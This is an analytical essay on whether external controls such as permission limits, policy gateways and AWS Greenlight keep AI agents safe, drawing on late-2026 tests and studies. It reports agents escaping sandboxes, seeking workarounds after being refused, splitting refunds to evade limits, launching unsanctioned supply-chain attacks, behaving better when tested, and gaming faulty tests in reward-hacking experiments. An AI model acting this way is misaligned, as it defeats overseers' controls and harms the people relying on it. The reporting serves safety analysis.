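The risk is higher when an agent keeps trying. Even if only 0.15 per cent of attempts succeed, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But it will probably fail many times first, and the shop can respond to those failures. If the shop's software stops the agent after ten blocked requests, the chance of a success falls to about 1.5 per cent. The car comparison makes an emergency stop sound less useful than it can be. Drivers wouldn't use the handbrake at every junction, but software can stop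 an agent automatically at the first signs of trouble, which may prevent most of the harm.

Garman made a related calculation in his re:Invent keynote, a week after the post. Mzekandaba quotes him as saying that an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35 per cent. The figure is closer to 37 per cent, assuming that a single error ruins the whole job and that errors are independent.

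In this case, assuming independence may make the agent look worse than it is. Suppose nine jobs in ten have no errors and in the tenth the agent gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of jobs now succeed. When errors cluster, an agent finishes more jobs without a mistake, whereas safeguards that fail together let more harm through. A company that knows only the average rates can't tell how much to trust its agents or its safeguards.

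### Regardless of what's running inside

Garman's phrase is nearly true of the shop's $50 limit. The payment system compares the requested refund with the limit, so it rejects a $60 refund whatever the model's abilities or motives, unless the model can break into the payment system itself. The refund rules in Brooker's box work the same way.

They matter a great deal for everything such a limit cannot settle, such as whether a summary of a patient's notes omits an allergy. To get that right, a company needs a better model or someone to check the model's work.

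Software is an especially difficult case. A company can keep a coding agent in a sandbox with no connection to anything important, but it will probably run the agent's program outside the sandbox eventually, where the program may have permissions the agent never had. If the agent put a flaw in the program, by mistake or deliberately, the sandbox has only delayed the harm. Somebody has to inspect the program before it leaves the sandbox, and that becomes harder as agents write more code than people can read.

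A barrier that holds one model may also fail to hold a stronger one. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and a model less skilled at hacking would probably have stayed inside. Garman's "regardless" is therefore supported only up to the capability of the strongest model that anyone has tested against the barrier. Several tests in the autumn of 2026 used very capable models.

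Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised a more basic objection to borrowing from the engineering of highly reliable products. Such engineering starts from a specification of exactly what the product must do and under what conditions, and AI has no such specification. Engineers who design a car's brakes know how heavy the car will be and how quickly it has to stop, so they can calculate the forces and test the brakes against the requirement. Nobody has specified as precisely what it would mean for an agent to run a business well, or to do research without harming anyone.

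A defender of Garman could answer that external controls need a much smaller specification. The shop can forbid refunds above $50 without defining good customer service. It only has to list the few actions the agent may take. This works for the refund agent because its job is narrow enough for a short list.

It works less well as the job gets broader. An agent told to improve a company's sales might need to change prices, write to customers, sign up suppliers and commission software. Each action is reasonable in some circumstances and ruinous in others, so the company must either forbid useful actions or rely on the agent's judgement. Byrnes's objection therefore applies most strongly to the agents that AI companies are most eager to build. It also applies to stress tests, since a tester has to know what counts as a failure.

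Google DeepMind proposed a fuller design in 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of mental work. The plan has two lines of defence against a model that might pursue aims its developers never intended. First, developers try to train the model to pursue the aims they intend, partly by using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. Second, they monitor the model and limit its access to reduce the harm if the training has failed. The plan compares such a model to an untrusted insider, an employee whom a company has let into the building but does not fully trust.

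Garman's post is almost entirely about the safeguards around the model. DeepMind's plan includes very similar safeguards but doesn't rely on them alone. Eric Brandwine found at Amazon that an agent looked for fewer ways around a refusal after engineers had explained the harm, which is a small piece of evidence for combining safeguards with good training. A well-trained model makes fewer attempts that the safeguards have to stop, and the safeguards limit the damage when training fails.

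But the arithmetic holds only if the two lines of defence fail independently, and they do not. Suppose that a monitor misses 5 per cent of an agent's honest mistakes. If the training has gone badly wrong and the model is trying to hide what it does, the monitor may miss far more, because the model will choose the actions it is least likely to catch. The outer controls may therefore work worst when the company needs them most. This is a good reason for engineers to test their controls against a model deliberately set to defeat them, and to care about what kind of model is running inside those controls.

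### Boldness, "hype" and halting models

According to the headline of Moore's TechRadar article, companies that get the foundation right can be bold. Garman himself ended by predicting that the organisations that lead with AI will be those that "also invest in the best engineering discipline" around their models. He may be right, but this is a claim about which companies will succeed, and a company could lead its market while leaving a good deal of risk to other people.

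The shop can reasonably let the agent work alone without settling any deep question about AI, because it stands to lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds. If the agent saves it a few hundred dollars a day and goes badly wrong once a year, and somebody notices by the next morning, the shop comes out well ahead.

The same reasoning is less reassuring when nobody can put a limit on the loss, or when the loss falls on somebody else. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI set up its tests. A company that weighs only its own losses will take more risk than it should, however good its engineers are. Companies may also respond to better controls by giving their agents wider access, just as a driver with good brakes may go faster. They get more work out of the agents but lose some of the added safety.

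Garman's view on stopping development of new models is less clear. Bensinger reports his warning that "hype" around AI safety can distract leaders from building better software that acts responsibly. The report's next sentence says that, according to Garman, this "might include halting production of new models, even though" competitors release models that are poorly tested or weakly protected. It is hard to tell what "this" ("that" in the Reuters report) refers to.

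It may refer to building responsible software. In that case, Garman thinks a responsible company may sometimes have to stop producing new models, even while careless competitors carry on. That position would be surprisingly close to Amodei's. It would also go further than Amazon's September statement, which Reuters and others reported as asking developers to hold back a model only until it was safe to release.

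Alternatively, "that" may refer to the distraction. Garman would then be treating a halt as one of the mistakes that hype might lead companies into, and his remark about careless competitors would suggest that a halt by one company achieves little. This reading fits better with his October warning against slowing down and his encouragement to be bold. The words "even though" slightly favour the first reading, because they sound like a concession from somebody prepared to stop alone. But Reuters directly quotes only the word "hype" in this passage, which is too little evidence to call Garman a supporter or an opponent of a pause.

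His complaint about distraction has some merit on either reading. OpenAI's agent escaped in September through an unfiltered DNS connection, and an engineer who spent an afternoon checking the network might have done more to prevent it than speeches about rogue AI. But worry about AI safety has also led companies to do this kind of work. OpenAI built much of its current containment after the Hugging Face breach, while politicians and other AI companies were demanding answers. It is hard to know how much it would have built without that alarm.

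### Which systems the argument covers

Garman's advice fits an agent that a business uses for a particular purpose. A person operates the agent, its purpose shows which permissions it needs, and the business controls the systems that enforce them. AWS's customers mostly want agents of this kind. Agents that do routine office work may also make most of the everyday mistakes, so advice limited to them can still prevent a lot of harm.

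The advice is harder to apply inside the companies that develop frontier models, even though Garman included them when he called for monitoring. A researcher operating a model there may be able to start enormous computing jobs or copy the model's weights, so an agent with "at most" her permissions could do serious damage. The company also cannot easily work out a narrower list of permissions from the task, because much research is meant to find out what the model can do. To test whether its model can break into computers, a company has to give it something to break into. It then relies on containment and on people responding quickly to an alarm, and the rule about a human operator's permissions offers little help.

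Freely downloadable models are a different problem because whoever runs one also chooses its controls. A criminal who downloads a model can give it every tool and password he has, and Garman's upper limit would allow this because the agent has no more permissions than its operator. Stress tests by the original developer won't change that, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help much either.

The advice still helps the criminal's likely victims. If the online shop has limited every employee and program to the permissions they need, an intruder who steals the clerk's password can refund at most $500 at a time and can't reach the salary files. This holds whether the intruder is a person or an agent, and whether the agent runs on AWS or in somebody's basement. Limiting permissions doesn't stop anyone from attacking, though, and a shop that has neglected its controls remains an easy target.

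Most coverage of the post repeated Garman's main points without assessing them. Hindustan Times emphasised its call for tighter permissions and continuous testing, while Skai.gr presented it as an attempt to answer growing worries about agents acting out of control. Neither the sponsors of the kill-switch bill nor the leading advocates of a slowdown appear to have published a detailed reply. One reason for the limited response may be that security engineers would find little to dispute in his advice on permissions.

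## The controls Amazon announced in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, eight days after his post, Garman gave the keynote at AWS's re:Invent conference in Las Vegas. The main safety announcement was AWS Greenlight, which checks each action an agent requests against rules the customer has approved and blocks any action that breaks them. Garman also said AWS has a business reason for wanting agents under control, because it now thinks of them as customers.

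### Agents as customers

Garman called the agent "an important new customer that we're listening closely to" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). He had already told Furrier that agents are "the super users of the cloud today". A human analyst sends a database one query, reads the answer and decides what to ask next, whereas an agent can split the same job into thousands of queries and run them all at once. Garman also said agents want their computing power within milliseconds.

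A coding agent may well choose which cloud services a new program uses, even though it doesn't pay for them. Garman agreed with Furrier that winning over developers increasingly means winning over their agents.

Companies will buy all this computing only if they trust agents with serious work. Garman told the audience that those that don't will use agents only "for small tasks". Faisal lists cost and security as the other two problems Garman addressed. To control cost, AWS announced spending caps on Bedrock, which should keep an agent stuck in a loop from running up a huge bill overnight.

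Most companies currently control agents by having a person review important decisions. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, because the agents are always waiting for somebody. Brandwine had said in June that the reviewers soon stop paying attention. With Greenlight, people approve the rules in advance and software applies them to every action.

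### From plain language to an enforced rule

Greenlight blocks an agent from using any tool or reaching any network address until the customer's team allows it (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The team then chooses source material, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of the agent's past tool requests, and a large language model drafts rules from it. People can also write rules in ordinary language. Developers who use Kiro, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can start the process by typing "govern my agent".

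Greenlight translates the rules into mathematical form and examines them with automated reasoning, a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. Suppose a shop has a rule that lets its refund agent issue refunds of less than $500. It also has an older rule, which everyone has forgotten, that lets any program in the customer-service group issue refunds of less than $1,000. A tester could try a hundred requests without hitting on the combination that matters. Automated reasoning looks for any possible request that meets both of these conditions:

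a rule permits the request, and the refund agent is asking for $500 or more

If the refund agent belongs to the customer-service group, a $700 refund meets both conditions, and the shop learns that its limit doesn't hold. If no request can meet both, the software has proved that the limit holds for every amount, including those nobody would have thought to try.

AWS has used the technique on its own systems for more than a decade. One of its tools checks whether a customer's stored files are open to the internet, which can depend on millions of combinations of settings, according to Mzekandaba. A proof covers all these combinations at once, but only if the mathematical description of the system includes them.

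Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded requests the change would have blocked. Greenlight then sends the approved rules to either the gateway of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, or the Strands Box sandbox. Software there checks every tool request before it runs and blocks any that breaks a rule.

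The agent cannot change the rules because AWS keeps them outside the software that runs the agent. "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," said Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS. The protection still depends on ordinary account security, because an agent that got hold of an administrator's credentials could presumably edit the rules.

Greenlight was in preview in December, so customers could try it before AWS had finished it. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to use it to check its agents against the thousands of policies lenders must follow and to record the reason for each decision.

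### What AgentCore Policy already did

AWS's Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, describes Greenlight as the first service of its kind, but one part of it, a feature called Policy, has enforced rules at the AgentCore gateway since at least 3 March 2026, when AWS published *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer writes a rule in plain language, and Policy converts it to Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions. The design is close to the box that Brooker described in January.

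AWS argues that this approach works on a large scale only if customers find the rules easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A single refund limit meets that condition, but it is much less obvious that a mortgage lender's thousands of policies do. Automated reasoning should help most in cases like the lender's.

Frank Dickson, the principal analyst at Dickson Research, agrees that enforcing rules outside the agent is nothing new, noting that Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for it in April. But he considers Greenlight real progress because it checks the rules themselves before they reach an agent, as CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports. Greenlight searches the orders in which an agent could call its tools for any that would break a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, a typical way for data to leak.

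Dickson adds that Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened during a task. AWS has given Policy a similar ability through a second open-source language, Dogwood. The AgentCore gateway could already enforce customers' rules, so Greenlight's main advance seems to be in how customers write and examine them. Greenlight doesn't yet support several agents working together, though AWS plans to add this, so it can't catch agents that combine their permissions.

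### A refund above the limit

AWS's documentation for Policy uses a refund agent as an example. The plain-language rule allows a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds "when the refund amount is less than $500". The Cedar version permits a refund when the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500. AWS also supplies a test in which the agent requests a $750 refund, with "Defective product" as the reason.

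Suppose a customer complains about this order and the agent decides to refund it. The agent prepares a request with the order number, amount and reason, which must pass through the gateway to reach the refund tool. The gateway confirms that the user is "refund-agent" and that the rule applies to this tool, then compares the amount with the limit. The gateway denies the request because the rule permits only refunds below 500, this one is for 750, and anything that no rule permits is refused.

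The refund tool never receives the request, so no money moves. The gateway logs the decision. The reason for the refund doesn't affect the decision, because it isn't part of the rule.

The agent keeps running after its request is refused and can try something else. Ideally it would pass the complaint to a manager, but it might instead look for another way to give the customer $750, just as Amazon's own agents looked for another way to delete a database when they lacked permission.

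### Refunds that are each small enough

The easiest way around the limit is to split the refund. If the agent requests a $400 refund on the order and then another for $350, the gateway allows both because each is below $500. The customer receives the full $750 without the agent breaking the rule. An agent that is trying to be helpful could easily think of this, without any bad intent.

To catch this, the shop needs a rule that takes account of earlier refunds:

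earlier refunds on this order + this refund < $500

The gateway would allow the $400 refund but refuse the $350 one, which would bring the total to $750. Brooker's sample policy lacked such a rule, and AWS now offers one way to write it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rules on cumulative effects among those customers can write, along with limits on how often an agent may act and requirements that it take actions in a certain order.

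The new rule still leaves a gap because it applies to each order separately. An agent could pay out $49,900 by refunding $499 on each of a hundred orders. A daily limit of $2,000 on the agent's total refunds would stop it after four refunds totaling $1,996. But if the shop had to recall a faulty kettle, the same limit would block refunds to customers with valid claims, and somebody would have to decide whether to raise it.

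The agent could still refund people who aren't owed money, up to the daily limit. The shop could require the agent to confirm with the warehouse that the goods have come back before it issues a refund. This would prevent many bad refunds, but Dickson notes that Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If the warehouse system wrongly reports that a parcel has arrived, the agent can issue the refund without breaking the rule.

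### Translation errors

Greenlight's proofs are about the translated rule, so they can't help if the translation is wrong. A manager who tells the shop's staff that the agent may refund "up to $500" probably means to include $500, but AWS's sample rule would block a refund of exactly that amount, which is a harmless mistake. A rule against refunds to bank accounts in the "UK" would be more dangerous if some requests gave the country as "United Kingdom", because, as Dickson points out, a rule written for one spelling doesn't cover another. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or the tool request provides it.

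AWS acknowledges this problem in its documentation. It warns that "precision is essential for security" and advises customers to review the rules that Policy generates and test them in log-only mode before using them in live systems. In that mode, the gateway records the requests it would have refused but doesn't block them. In June, AWS gave a similar warning about a related product that uses automated reasoning to check a model's answers. The quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

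Garman was less careful when he said in his keynote that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". A rule can't be misinterpreted after it is translated into logic, but the language model that drafts or translates it can make mistakes. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes an even bolder promise from Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, that Greenlight offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". If Greenlight works as designed, it should enforce the written rule every time, but that doesn't help a shop whose written rule is wrong.

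Testing a rule on past requests is a good way to find mistakes that would disrupt normal work. It is less effective at finding rules that allow too much, because an ordinary month's records contain few of the strange requests the rule is supposed to stop. Dickson also notes that some of the mathematical checks are inconclusive, and the customer then has to settle the question another way.

### Actions that never reach the gateway

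The gateway can refuse only the requests that go through it. AWS says that Policy covers "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". If a developer has left the password for the payment database in a file the agent can read, and the agent can connect to that database directly, it can bypass the refund rule.

According to Dickson, AWS acknowledges a similar limit on Greenlight's permission check. The check covers only the gateway and agent environment that the customer names, and it does not test whether the agent can reach any other gateway. A large company may have dozens of agents that different teams have set up, so it would first need a reliable list of what each one can connect to.

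Shashi Bellamkonda, a principal research director at Infotech, adds that the connected tools must work as intended. OpenAI's package service didn't work as intended in July, and a gateway that checked only whether the agents were allowed to call it would have let their requests through. Greenlight refuses unapproved network addresses, which should block many direct connections, but it can't make a badly designed tool safe once the agent has permission to use it.

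### Rules nobody thought to write

Bellamkonda wanted to know what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. AWS says Greenlight blocks the agent from using any tool that nobody has approved. This is probably the best feature of the design, because the shop only has to list the tools it wants the agent to use, rather than foresee every tool the agent might find on its network.

It is harder to foresee everything an agent might do with an approved tool. An agent with permission to email customers could promise one of them a free replacement every year for life. The refund rules wouldn't stop the email because sending it moves no money, and the shop may not have thought to write a rule about promises. Even a written rule may not be enough, because, as Bellamkonda notes, an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Finance can set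 a refund limit as a number, but the legal, security and communications departments may want rules that are much less exact.

AWS's solution is to let Greenlight suggest rules that people missed. It draws on the agent's past behaviour and on AWS Context, a new product meant to give agents a shared picture of how a company works. Garman said in the keynote that this catches "nuances that were never written down". After deployment, Greenlight can propose changes based on recent activity, but people have to approve them.

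This should help with unwritten customs, but it could also turn a bad habit into an official rule. If the agent has been issuing refunds without checking for a receipt, the records will make this look normal. The team is supposed to catch such mistakes when it reviews the proposal, but if proposals are frequent and nearly always sensible, the reviewers may become as careless as the people who used to approve individual actions.

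Dickson thinks writing the right rules is harder than enforcing them. At most companies, he says, the real policies are in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. Mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. He advises customers to run new rules in log-only mode first and to give each one a named owner. He also suggests treating every result that depends on an assumption as a list of things to check. Until the rules have proved trustworthy, he would keep a person present for any irreversible action. This is good advice, but it postpones much of the independence that AWS is promising for work such as moving money.

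### What AWS gains

A week after Garman argued that safety comes from the engineering around an AI system, AWS was offering some of that engineering for sale. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, writes that AWS wants to "govern the work, not just supply the compute". CCS Insight's *In the Agentic AI Noise, AWS Is Selling Control* describes AWS's larger aim as becoming the layer in which companies build, govern and run their agents. AWS can pursue this aim whichever company has the best model, because its controls also work with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

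The market could be large. Millward reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley found that security and trust were the main limit on companies' spending on AI. The bank estimated that American companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million spend $34 billion to $46 billion a year on AI models that charge by use. It expected this spending to grow by about 30 per cent, or roughly $10 billion to $14 billion, over the following year, and to double in its most optimistic case. AWS would receive only part of that money, but it could earn more from the extra work companies give their agents than from Greenlight itself.

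AWS's partners, the firms that help customers install and use its products, also stand to gain. Garman told them at the conference that customers "need your help" to put these tools in place, which suggests that governing an agent may take much more than typing a short instruction. The research firm IDC suggested that partners could sell ready-made sets of rules for regulated industries, which could save a small bank from having to write its own.

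A customer that has spent a year writing rules for one cloud provider may be reluctant to move to another. Bellamkonda notes that AWS has published no terms for exporting Greenlight's rules. AWS has made Cedar, Dogwood and Strands Box open source, which should make some of the work easier to reproduce elsewhere. But a customer that moved would still have to connect the rules to new tools and check them again.

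AWS's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but there was little in early December. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reports that John Furrier, who had interviewed Garman before the keynote, thought companies would need provable security before they could rely on agents. Dickson praised AWS for listing the assumptions behind each result, including how the software rounds numbers, but warned that customers' promises to use Greenlight are not the same as success in live systems.

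The customer also decides whom the rules protect. Greenlight could enforce a rule that protects strangers from a shop's agent, but the shop has less reason to pay for that rule than for a limit on its own refunds, unless the law or a contract makes it responsible for the damage its agent does.

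## What tests from autumn 2026 show about limits placed around AI agents

In early December 2026 customers had little independent evidence about Greenlight, but other tests bear on the idea behind it. If engineering can control outcomes whatever model is running inside, as Garman wrote, then changing only the model should make little difference. Several tests from that autumn made this comparison, and the difference was often large. The evidence for Garman's practical advice was somewhat stronger than the evidence for this claim.

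### Attacks that ordinary good practice would stop

The best evidence for Garman's argument came on 24 November, the day after his post. Three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that people had carried out with AI's help. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes their conclusion: "Nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented." The officials recommended established good practice, careful technical controls, and "zero trust", an approach closely related to least privilege in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network.

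The attackers used software that security firms wrote for red teaming, along with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to better ones. They exploited weaknesses that organisations already knew about, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found a way in within 90 minutes. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's message is that the basics still matter, but AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect them.

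AI developers had also made basic mistakes. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most did so by simple means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The Hugging Face breach, which involved previously unknown flaws, was more sophisticated than most.

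The NCSC's finding is the judgement of people who handle incidents, not the result of an experiment, and it covers only the attacks they know about. It also describes what good practice could do if organisations followed it, but many still run old systems that nobody maintains or watches.

The finding is reassuring for the online shop with the refund agent, at least about outside attackers. Most attackers will try well-known weaknesses, which the shop can fix, and one who takes over the agent gets only the agent's narrow permissions. The NCSC was not writing about agents that misbehave without an attacker, so its finding doesn't show how the shop's own agent will act.

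### A network that stopped one model but not the next

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a much less reassuring result a week later. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing how well AI models can hack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

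Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI had built by December, has stronger defences. Its designers worked out how someone might attack it and had the design reviewed for security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). They did not plant a way in, so a model has to find one they missed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment halted the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its true success rate at 78 per cent or more, so it could still fail sometimes. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on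 Its Own?* (2026).

Anyone who had tested Zero Energy only against GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have concluded that its defences worked. But GPT-5.6 Sol's two successors got through the same kind of defences every time they finished a run. These results are a clear counterexample to the idea that a barrier holds regardless of the model it faces.

Three conditions made the test easier than attacking a real company. First, AISI ran the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products to block help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

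The test also had nobody defending the network, so it left out the constant monitoring that Garman recommended alongside firm limits. A real security team would have had more than five hours to notice even the quickest attack. NCSC officials said that fast, large-scale AI attacks create a lot of "noise" that defenders can track, but they were describing the attacks seen so far, and a stronger model might make less noise.

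An error in the setup gave the models a head start. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage also described a mistake about access. A shop could make a similar mistake, since even specialists who build networks to test hackers made one.

The models in AISI's test had instructions to attack a whole company network. The shop asks its agent to answer complaints, and the agent can reach only a gateway and a few tools. AISI did not test a strong model against such a small target, where it would probably find far fewer flaws to exploit. But the gateway and the payment system are software too, and a flaw in either could let the agent exceed the $50 refund limit.

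GPT-6 Astra failed against some targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, set it challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the hardest group, called "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent, and also no elite challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently a rough guide. The results show the improvement from one model to the next more clearly than the exact skill level of either.

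The NCSC responded to AISI's result the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its advice is still fairly ordinary. It tells IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

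The NCSC's two statements, made a week apart, are compatible because the November one described past attacks, many of which used cheap models, while the December one responded to what the best models could do in a test. The November finding may not stay true for long if attackers get cheap models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether a model tries to get out

A model that can leave a sandbox may not try to. Some models overstep their limits more readily than others, and newer models aren't always better at staying within them. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs depend on.

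Such differences add up over a long job. Suppose a cautious model uses 3 per cent of the stray passwords it finds, and a reckless one uses 40 per cent (both rates are invented). If an agent finds ten during a job and its decisions are independent, the chance that it uses at least one is about 26 per cent with the cautious model (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and more than 99 per cent with the reckless one. Real rates are hard to measure, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

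A more restrained model would help the shop only where the shop's own controls had a gap. If the refund agent can reach only its own credentials, it doesn't matter whether the model would use others. But if somebody has left another password within the agent's reach, the model's restraint may be the only protection left. Switching to a more cautious model would then make the shop much safer, and switching back would undo this, though the agent's list of permissions wouldn't change.

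### Teams in which no agent is responsible for safety

Companies increasingly have several agents work on a job together, and a team can make worse decisions than any of its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

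In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even a program that picked them perfectly would go well over budget:

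(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal for the other, and the teams gave up much more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

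Stronger models don't always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on different work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The programmer agents mostly kept to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but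 adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing reduced this advantage to about 4 points. The researchers had another Claude model score these behaviours from the agents' records. It had information about how each run turned out, which may have biased its scores, though it had to quote evidence for them. The same explanation worked less well on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document that the project manager wrote for everyone raised it by 15 points. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in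 both tasks.

This is good evidence for Garman's view that the design of the whole system matters. It isn't evidence for external controls, because a safety lead is a model following an instruction, and no outside software makes it do the job. The remedy depends on the model looking after patients once it has that responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic, so somebody should test the remedy on other companies' models.

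Narrow permissions would not have protected the patients, since every team had permission to write a bad program. If the shop divided its complaints among nine agents, the refund limits would still hold. But the limits wouldn't help any of them notice a suspicious number of kettle refunds across the shop, unless somebody was assigned to check for that.

### How cheating spreads

Agents also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. He told them not to get around the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it got around the tests to make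 its program pass.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11 to 30 per cent. Across the rounds, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

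A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Only 4 out of 68 team agents cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

Like the controls Garman recommends, the automatic check in these experiments was outside the model and always applied the same rule. But the rule contained a mistake, and many agents apparently took the check's approval as permission to ignore their instructions. A company could easily overlook this side effect when it tests a control with one agent at a time.

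When agents saw a note that an audit had later reversed the approval, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, although in nearly every case the record showed that the reviewer had rejected it.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. In one experiment, a cheater whose work carried no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when the agents also saw one warning and to 2 when they saw two. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents should be able to warn the team before the work is accepted.

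The model made a difference here too. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and every other OpenAI model Vaid tried was also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

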